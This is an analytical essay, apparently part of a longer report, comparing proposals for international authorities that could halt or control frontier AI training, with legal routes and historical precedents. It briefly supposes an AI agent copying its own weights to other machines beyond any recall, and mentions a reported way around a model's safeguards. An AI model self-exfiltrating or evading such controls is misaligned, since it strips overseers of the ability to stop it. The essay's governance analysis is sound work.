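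A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, because anyone may have a copy. The MIRI draft therefore aims only to prevent large modifications to such models. The same problem would arise if someone stole a private model's weights or an AI agent copied them to other machines. The authority could then search for large clusters running the model, but would probably miss many small ones.

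### Who would decide under the MIRI draft

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act by consensus, so each could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, supervise inspections and classify research. Any training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The technical body could also order a pause if a model under training showed worrying abilities.

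The director-general would have one power that closely resembles temporary emergency control. If waiting posed a security risk, he or she could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The director-general could therefore lower the legal limit on training the day after an accident, though the two governments would keep their vetoes. This would work only if the technical body already existed and had inspectors in place, because states that founded it after the accident would have to build the whole system first.

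The United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites, which is a serious weakness in the rules. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but that decision requires consensus. Scher and colleagues compensate by relying on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. That would help each country spot possible cheating by the other, but it would not give inspectors access to the sites.

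If a state seemed to be developing superintelligence anyway, others could take "protective actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. A state taking such action would need credible evidence, would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, and would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. In *Article XII*, a version of this clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council would also report to a conference of all the parties.

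The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to keep, especially for a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act on threats to their survival regardless of any treaty, so it is better to agree on conditions beforehand. This is plausible as deterrence, but fewer states would join an interim authority if its terms permitted military strikes.

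The treaty has no end date. One condition for loosening its restrictions is that researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a less restrictive design in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, a post announcing it, call Plan A a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan takes the form of a story about what the United States, China and other countries should do. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report, outlines the steps:

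1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. Existing ones stay in use.
2. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
3. From 2030 to 2035 people use AI more and more widely, but its abilities may not exceed those of the best human experts.
4. From 2035 to 2039 the cap stays in place while researchers learn to train honest AI systems reliably and check that they are safe.
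5. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the rules, and development continues towards superintelligence.

The hold from 2035 is often called a pause, though economic activity would continue, with AI doing about 85% of all work by then in this scenario. Semafor's *View* (2026) describes a pause of only "a couple of years", which may refer to the first halt. The first halt most resembles an interim measure, because it stops new models quickly and leaves the permanent rules for later. But it begins with a deal between two governments, and under the plan they have most of the following year to build the consortium.

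Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree about secrecy. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, developers make all AI research public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* suggests that this openness would help people identify and stop dangerous developments. Under the MIRI draft, publishing the same research could be a crime. Openness makes cheating by a declared company easier to notice, but it also gives new methods to anyone with hidden chips. The right choice therefore depends largely on how many chips the authority has failed to find.

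For enforcement, Plan A would have the countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", apparently meaning that each could destroy the others' computing capacity if they broke the deal. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan also lists more modest steps. One would cap research and development at 20% of a company's computing power, leaving the other 80% to serve customers. Another is a kit that would convert existing chips to only run models. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

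Semafor's writer compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. That is a fair criticism of the plan's political assumptions, although a serious incident is one of the few things that might make leaders act that way. The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent halt, called Plan S, but prefers Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

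### A halt built into the chips

Another group of researchers proposes controlling which chips factories make. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), some of them argue for a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Some of the new chips would have a particular model built into their circuits. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more.

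They are more optimistic about detection than Scher and colleagues, mainly because they want to stop only much larger training runs. They estimate that training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which a developer could hardly hide. A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A high cap is thus easier to enforce, but it lets developers build anything up to the present frontier. Governments might find that too permissive after an incident that involved a frontier model.

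The hardwired pause would do little in the first months of an emergency, because existing chips could still train models and their replacements would take time to design and manufacture. The hardwired pause could follow an interim halt if states decided to make the restrictions last.

### Audits and the emergency switch

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models, information security and management practices for inspection. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Several institutes already exist, so the network could probably start work sooner than a new agency. In 2025, however, Scholefield and colleagues did not include China in their list of countries with institutes,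 and a network without China could not pause a Chinese project.

The quality of the tests is a bigger problem. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, partly because nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The burden of proof therefore matters. If auditors must show that a model is dangerous, the developer can proceed when the results are inconclusive. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe would instead keep a halt in place, and present tests might never be good enough to end it.

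MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its proponents first put it forward in 2023, when Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, describes it as the only institution in the world that could develop the most advanced AI. Everybody else would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, and those approaching that limit would have to provide evidence of safety before going ahead. MAGIC would be permanent, but it would have an emergency function, which Miotti calls a "kill switch", with three parts:

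- Detection: regulators monitor frontier development continuously.
- Alarm: they activate the emergency plan if the risk rises above an acceptable level or a catastrophe is imminent.
- Response: they halt dangerous development or withdraw access to models already in use.

Regulators would hold regular drills, timing how long it took them to stop a training run or take a model offline. This is a good idea that would suit almost any of the other designs, and national governments could adopt it without a treaty. But a kill switch could not stop a model that had already spread to other people's machines, which may be when regulators would most want to use it.

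### A one-month pause

The proposal closest to a short interim measure is informal and unfinished. Under it, the United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once AI began to speed up technological progress dramatically. An expert panel would decide when that point had come, using AI tests and data on investment and the economy. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties, including any restrictions on further AI development. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own work and did not try to steal American models.

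The proposal's main attraction is that the leading country would give up little. If American developers were more than a month ahead, they would still be ahead after the pause. The pause would also give politicians a clear moment to act, and they could extend the convention if they needed more time. The trigger is a stage of AI development, but the same commitment could apply after a catastrophic incident if the panel decided that one had occurred.

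The proposal faces several objections. The lead might be shorter than expected, and rivals could use the month to steal models. The experts might declare the moment too early, or progress might be so fast that the convention met too late. A winning country might ignore what it had signed. It would also be difficult to check that others had paused. On Scher and colleagues' schedule, governments could register clusters of 1,000 chips or more within a month, but not clusters of 100. American officials would have good evidence about the largest Chinese data centres but would have to trust China about the rest. That might be acceptable for a month, since a small cluster could not achieve much in that time, but it would be less acceptable if the convention kept extending the pause.

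### How the designs compare

| Design | What starts control | Who decides | What stops | What stays allowed | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | The treaty takes effect | United States and China, by consensus | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that advances general AI | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Unlimited |
| Plan A | A US–China deal in 2029 | The two governments, then a consortium of most countries | All new models at first, then any that exceed the best human experts | Existing models, then AI up to the cap | 2029 to 2040 |
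| Hardwired pause | International agreement | Cooperating states | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Running approved models | Possibly a decade or more |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | An audit finds unacceptable risk | Network of AI safety institutes | The development in question | Development that passes the audit | Standing oversight, with pauses as needed |
| MAGIC | The cap takes effect; regulators raise an alarm in an emergency | MAGIC and national regulators | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC; any dangerous model in an emergency | Most AI below the cap | Permanent |
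| One-month pause | Experts find that AI has begun to accelerate progress dramatically | United States, with advice from other countries | Frontier development | Other AI work | One month, extendable |

No detailed plan seems to exist for an international authority that would take over frontier AI after a disaster. None of these designs starts from an incident that has already happened. The Chatham House proposals do, but they don't include an international authority. A plan for one could include the 30-day order from the MIRI draft, the drills from MAGIC and the advance commitment from the one-month pause. Its designers would have to work out for themselves how to control a dangerous model already in use, a situation most of these proposals try to prevent by acting earlier.

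### What inspectors could verify now

Governments could already check some parts of a halt. They can find the largest data centres, and inspectors on site can confirm that chips are switched off. Anyone can see that a public AI service has gone offline, but not whether the company still uses the model internally. It is harder to tell what a working data centre is doing, and hardest to show that nobody is doing forbidden research.

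*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to address that last problem. The easiest to introduce rely on people and could begin within weeks of an incident. Governments could interview researchers, use their intelligence services, and require several employees of each company to sign statements that it is obeying the rules. They could also protect and reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements would do little against a competent state determined to cheat, but a secret project needs many staff, any of whom might reveal it.

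A legal right to inspect does not guarantee that inspections will take place. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever done so. Permanent inspectors have a better record. The American nuclear regulator has stationed its own staff at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and an AI authority could station inspectors at the few companies that matter most.

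The automated methods are more promising in the long run but less ready. An AI system could review all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Tools that prove which data a developer used, or detect forbidden research in the questions people ask a model, also need more work. An authority set up in an emergency would have to start with human inspectors and add these tools later.

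Small experiments would escape nearly all of these methods. Scher cites an earlier study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have made about half of them with fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 undeclared. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually need a big cluster. If inspectors checked the code for every large training run at declared sites for methods that nobody had published before the halt, the team would need a large data centre of its own.

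Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. A halt also makes them more valuable, because a hidden project can advance while others have stopped. For now such a project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and probably only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a hidden project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there might be no researchers to interview or employees to blow the whistle.

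## Authority given by agreement among states

An international authority could inspect data centres or stop training runs only if states gave it the right to do so or the UN Security Council imposed it on them. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. (Harold Hongju Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.) How quickly such efforts could produce an authority depends largely on the legal form that governments choose. There are four main ways to create one by consent:

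| Route | Time to take effect | Whom it binds | How it reaches companies | States outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | Usually years, months at best | States that ratify | New national laws | Free to continue |
| Provisional application | From signature | States that agree to it, until they give notice | Existing national laws | Free to continue |
| Interim agreement | From signature, if governments can sign without ratifying | Signatories, until a permanent agreement replaces it | Existing national laws, or a parallel agreement that companies sign | Free to continue, and may join later |
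| Coalition | Days to about a year | Members, often only politically | Export controls, licences and rules on sales | May lose access to chips, cloud computing or markets |

The times in the table run from the end of negotiations, except for a coalition, which may need little formal negotiation.

### Full treaties

The normal treaty process can be slow, as the first binding international treaty on AI shows. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, but two years later only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report. The report quotes the lawyer Mujib Jimoh,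 who calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gained some credit by signing, but ratifying can require a vote in parliament and new legislation.

Negotiations on military AI have moved no faster. UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013, and the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, as Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

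A disaster can speed up treaty-making. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents was in force by 27 October. But that convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it mainly required them to share information. A treaty that closed data centres would require much more of its members, and it would achieve little until the United States and China had both joined.

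States can agree on a treaty sooner if they leave the difficult parts for later. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine framework conventions, in which states first accept general obligations and then spell them out in protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes adopting one swiftly, with protocols on the most urgent issues, including public safety and security. Both proposals are preventive, and the method suits prevention better than an emergency. After an incident, the most urgent need would be a halt, but that would have to wait for a protocol. This second step can take years. Governments adopted the climate framework convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding limits on emissions, took effect only in 2005.

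Signing a treaty has some legal effect even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a treaty to halt frontier training and then encouraged a company to start a huge training run would arguably break this rule. But the rule gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre, and it stops applying once the signatory makes clear that it won't join.

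### Applying a treaty before ratification

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can move faster by applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. This provisional application is legally binding, but unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end its duties by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

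The International Energy Agency is probably the best precedent for applying a treaty provisionally after a shock. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, cites it as an example of how quickly governments can move when they concentrate on what a new body needs to do. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973. Sixteen oil-importing countries signed the agency's founding agreement on 18 November 1974 and applied it from that day, although it did not formally enter into force until January 1976. They agreed to hold emergency stocks and to share oil in a severe shortage. Provisional application saved them 14 months of waiting for ratifications. It did not shorten the 13 months between the embargo and the signing, though a text drafted before the crisis might have. France did not join until 1992, and until then the agreement could not oblige it to share oil.

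Syria's acceptance of the Chemical Weapons Convention was much faster. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. On 14 September, Syria joined the convention and declared that it would apply it provisionally during the 30 days before its membership took effect. International inspectors arrived on 1 October. In this case, the treaty and the inspectorate already existed. The United States was also threatening air strikes, so Syria's consent was hardly free. Joining quickly also didn't ensure that Syria declared all its chemical weapons. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile, but investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

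The main limit on provisional application is national law. The energy agreement's signatories promised to apply it only as far as their own legislation allowed, and an AI agreement would probably include a similar reservation. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but presidents often make international agreements on their own authority. A president could therefore accept an emergency halt without waiting for the Senate, but could order companies to obey it only under powers Congress had already granted.

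Provisional arrangements can also last much longer than intended. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in January 1948, expecting a permanent trade organisation to follow soon, but they did not establish one until 1995.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

States can also sign a complete but temporary agreement and commit to negotiating its replacement. The best-known example is Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites.

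In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellite technology and wanted to start a commercial system quickly. It had founded a private company, Comsat, to develop one. European governments wanted to take part but did not want to make American control permanent while their own industries were catching up. An interim agreement suited both sides, and it took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, for governments that could sign without further approval.

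Governments signed one agreement, and the organisations that would run the system signed a second. For most countries these organisations were state telephone authorities, but for the United States it was Comsat, a company, which therefore accepted obligations directly as well as through American law. An interim authority for AI could copy this arrangement. Governments would accept the halt, and the leading developers would sign a second document setting out how inspectors could enter their data centres and which records they could see. Companies might sign within days, though each government would still need the power to act against a company that broke the agreement.

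Votes on the governing committee depended on each member's investment. Comsat started with 61%, Western European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%. Members who joined later could together take up to 17% of the total, reducing the original members' shares proportionally. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 61% × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

Comsat could pass any ordinary decision alone. For important ones, such as the choice of satellite, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so at the start a proposal required 73.5%. Britain and France together had enough votes to meet that requirement. The other members could not pass anything against Comsat's wishes. Comsat also handled the system's day-to-day management.

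The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement set a timetable for replacing them. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The aim was to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The conference opened in February 1969, but the talks went on until 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The deadline made the United States negotiate, but the interim terms stayed in force until the new agreements replaced them, so Comsat lost nothing by the delay.

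Still, the final agreements reduced American control. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board, whatever its investment. Each government had one vote in an assembly with limited powers. Comsat kept managing the system under contract until 1979, when the organisation's own staff took over.

### Why the United States gave way

The United States gave up control of Intelsat mainly because the system was of little use without other countries. An international call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments owned the stations in their countries and decided which calls went through them. By 1969 Intelsat had more than 60 members, and several had alternatives. France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to build their own satellite, and the Soviet Union was planning a rival network. The United States wanted a single global system under Western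 leadership. It could accept a compromise because American companies would still build most of the satellites and Comsat would remain the largest shareholder.

Two proposals for AI use Intelsat as their model, though neither was designed for the aftermath of an incident. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers how states might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that Intelsat is a closer match for such a project than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN (the European physics laboratory), because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds draft treaty text. It suggests that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to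 become a dictatorship, but acknowledges uncertainty about some details.

The comparison with Intelsat is weaker for a halt. Intelsat earned money and shared it among its members, whereas a halt would mostly impose losses, and the leading country would lose the most. Intelsat also needed foreign partners to connect calls at the other end, but an American company can train a model without a partner abroad, so foreign governments cannot withhold anything as essential.

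The United States depends on other countries for its chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, a Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, and much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. These countries could in principle use this dependence as leverage, as Intelsat's members did with their ground stations. However, they also depend on American protection and technology, so they would probably do this only if they were very frightened.

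After an incident, the leading state's best reason to share control would be fear of an accident in another country. It can stop its own companies under its own laws, but it cannot inspect its rival's laboratories without an agreement. Under an interim agreement, it would gain that access in return for accepting a temporary limit on its lead. That is a real incentive, although it might not persuade a government convinced that it could win the race safely.

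The Europeans accepted inferior terms in 1964 because they expected them to be temporary, and China might do the same. The United States would presumably insist on a veto, as Comsat had. China would want one too, and if both had one, either could block a permanent agreement while leaving the interim one in force. The drafters would therefore need a stronger incentive than Intelsat's deadline. For example, each side's veto could weaken after a fixed date, or the inspectors' powers could expire if talks had not produced a permanent agreement.

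### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States made its most ambitious offer to share control of a dangerous technology, and the Soviet Union refused it. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June, ten months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The case differs from temporary control of AI after an incident because the bombings were deliberate and the proposed authority would have been permanent. But the dispute over the plan would probably recur in any negotiation where one party is ahead in the technology.

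Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines to reactors. It would license and inspect less dangerous work, and do its own research so that it understood what it was inspecting. Most of the proposal came from an earlier American report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company.

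Baruch added immediate punishment for violations, and told the commission there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Without that veto, the Soviet Union would have lost its main protection in a UN where the United States could usually win a majority. Acheson thought the addition was a mistake, and I find his reasoning hard to answer. He argued that punishing a great power would in practice mean war, and that no voting rule would settle whether to fight one.

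Removing the veto over findings may be more realistic than removing the veto over punishment. According to an article in IPS Journal, members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own report. That rule could work for an AI authority with many members. But if only the United States and China sat on its council, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the rule would let each adopt findings against the other on its own.

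The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would take control in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. Neither government moved far from its position. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

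Each side reasonably feared going first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would reveal the location of its mines and factories and give up its bomb project, while the United States still had its weapons and could decide to keep them. If the United States destroyed its weapons first, it would lose its advantage before it knew whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Even if both sides had complied, Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have been forbidden to find out.

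A simple example shows how this would apply to AI. Suppose that one country is 12 months ahead, both advance at the same pace, and inspections take four months to set up:

- If the leader stops first and the follower secretly continues, the lead shrinks to eight months before anyone can check.
- If the follower stops and admits inspectors first, the lead grows to 16 months, and the leader also learns where the follower's data centres are.
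- If both switch off their largest data centres on the same day, the lead stays close to 12 months, apart from whatever smaller hidden sites can achieve.

Simultaneous steps are therefore the fairest start, and they are more practical now than in 1946. Satellites can show whether a very large data centre has stopped drawing power, but no comparable method could have revealed a small stock of bombs then. A data centre can also be restarted after a shutdown, so neither side has to destroy anything to show good faith. The agreement could then widen inspection in small stages, with each side taking a similar risk at each one.

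The follower would still have to accept staying behind, and its government may regard that as the purpose of the agreement, whatever the safety case. Browne (2026) argued in August, in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, that China would see an arms-control agreement on powerful AI as containment and that there was no prospect of one. The politics have also changed since 1946, when the leading country made the offer. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution in July 2025. The United States now rejects global control. An incident might persuade it to negotiate, but China would still want to know whether the halt would last only until American companies had fixed their own problem.

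### Coalitions and export controls

A group of like-minded states can act without waiting for others. Each member uses its own laws, so the group may not need a treaty. Lawfare published a proposal with three commitments: members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The third would rely on export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing. The proposal is designed for prevention, but a coalition could adopt its methods after an incident.

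Governments already have the legal power to impose export controls, so they can act relatively quickly, but coordinating controls can take months even among allies. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023, but their own controls did not take effect until that July and September, respectively. An accident that frightened all three governments might shorten that 11-month gap considerably.

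The controls would also work slowly. They would block new chips, but a state outside the coalition could keep training for years on the chips it already had. For an interim halt of six months, the threat of losing future supplies would matter more than the loss itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would go further and deny non-members both AI chips and the means of making them. That would give outsiders strong reasons both to join and to build their own chip industry.

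Countries without frontier developers can instead use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that states such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members could together make independent audits and pre-release testing a condition of market access. Companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, whatever their own governments thought. But a developer could accept a few months of lost sales and continue training, so this method suits lasting standards better than an emergency stop.

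Informal agreements are also easy to leave. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office. Another difficulty is that the officials responsible for AI have different jobs in different countries. The IPS Journal essay notes that the Basel committee of banking regulators works because its members have roughly the same job at home. In an AI emergency, the first call might connect a trade minister, a cybersecurity chief and a scientific adviser, only one of whom had the power to give companies orders.

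The greatest danger is that two coalitions form. Browne describes an American-led group, Pax Silica, that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and a Chinese effort to supply emerging economies with open-source models. *Tech leaders to UN* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that China's ambassador warned the Security Council in September against a "petty us-vs-them clique" in technology. If Pax Silica's members halted their own training and cut off China's chip supply, they would be asking China to stop while treating it as an opponent, and China might well use the pause to catch up. A coalition therefore works best when it includes every state that could build a frontier model, which would make it close to the US–China agreement it was meant to replace.

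### The US order of June 2026

The American order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is the clearest recent case of one government changing access to frontier AI worldwide within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. That evening, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

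The government did not publish the letter, so most public details of the order come from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the basic facts have some independent support. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* names the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as its signatory.

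The reasons for the order are much less certain. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Nobody outside the government can properly judge that claim without seeing the government's evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

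The legal basis is also inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but using one to bar all foreigners from a model that had been freely available was unprecedented. Just Security also notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling it out.

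An interim authority could use similar national powers to take a dangerous model offline on the first day of an emergency, if the model ran on American servers. These powers would be much less useful for stopping development, because export controls govern who receives a technology. An order like this one might not prevent American staff from training a new model in the United States.

Secret orders would be a problem for any joint halt. If the United States and China each agreed to send private orders to their own companies, neither could easily confirm that the other had sent them or that they contained the agreed terms. Governments would need to show each other the text, even if they kept the technical evidence confidential. They would also need a common standard for that evidence, since a foreign government that lost access to a model because of an unexplained order would have little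 reason to help enforce the next one.

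## Authority imposed by the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind every member state. By contrast, the US Commerce Department can take an American model offline within hours by sending a letter, but it cannot stop a Chinese training run. The Council can also act quickly when its members agree, as it did in August 1990, when it imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. It has never used these powers to control AI, so its decisions on war, terrorism, disease and weapons are the best guides to how it might do so.

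### The steps of Chapter VII

The Council's power to give orders comes mainly from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and may then decide what to do. Member states have agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their other treaties. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, which would include a company training a model in its home country, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

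Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or communications. According to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a nonprofit that follows the Council's work, the article's reference to "other means of communication" gives some support for measures against digital networks. That could matter if the Council wanted to disconnect a data centre where a dangerous model was running. Under Article 48 the Council can require action from all members or only some, so it could place the main duties on the few countries that host frontier developers and very large data centres. Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, which could include an inspectorate.

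Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures that keep a situation from getting worse, without prejudice to anybody's rights. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists ceasefires and troop withdrawals as typical examples, and a one-month suspension of large training runs would follow the same logic. But lawyers disagree about whether such calls are binding, and the exception to the ban on intervening in domestic affairs does not clearly extend to them. If the Council wanted a compulsory halt, it would do better to order one under Article 41.

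The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Every decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can block any decision that isn't procedural by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto.

| Decision | Charter article | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss an incident and hear witnesses | 27(2) | No |
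| Investigate a dispute | 34 | Yes, but a party to the dispute should abstain |
| Find a threat to the peace | 39 | Yes |
| Call for a temporary standstill | 40 | Yes |
| Order a halt, inspections or sanctions | 41 | Yes |
| Create a body with powers over states | 29 and 41 | Yes |
| Authorise military force | 42 | Yes |

### Could an AI incident be a threat to the peace?

The Charter does not define "threat to the peace". Wilson points out in *Collective Security, 'Threats to the Peace', and the Ebola Outbreak* that Article 39 requires neither an armed attack nor a dispute between states. Since the Cold War, the Council has found threats in human rights abuses, terrorism and the overthrow of elected governments. Wilson regards these findings as essentially political and thinks only an extreme one would exceed the Council's powers.

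Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, challenged those powers in 1995 before the court that was trying him, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). He argued that the Council had no right to create the tribunal, because Chapter VII does not mention courts and the Council is not a judicial body. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected both arguments. They held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and that the article excludes nothing except armed force. They also held that the Council can create a body with powers it lacks itself. By the same reasoning, it could create an AI inspectorate without having any technical role of its own.

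The judges described the Council's discretion as very wide but not unlimited, since the Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles. Their decision is better authority on what the Council may do about a threat than on what counts as one, because Yugoslavia was already at war when the Council created the tribunal and the judges saw no need to decide how broadly a threat could be defined. They were also ruling on the legality of their own court.

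In *Resolution 2177 (2014)*, adopted unanimously on 18 September, the UN Security Council called the extent of the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security. A record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to The Global Observatory. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) notes that the Council had never before treated a disease outbreak as such a threat in itself. No state had attacked another and the Council blamed nobody, so an AI accident with no obvious culprit could also qualify as a threat.

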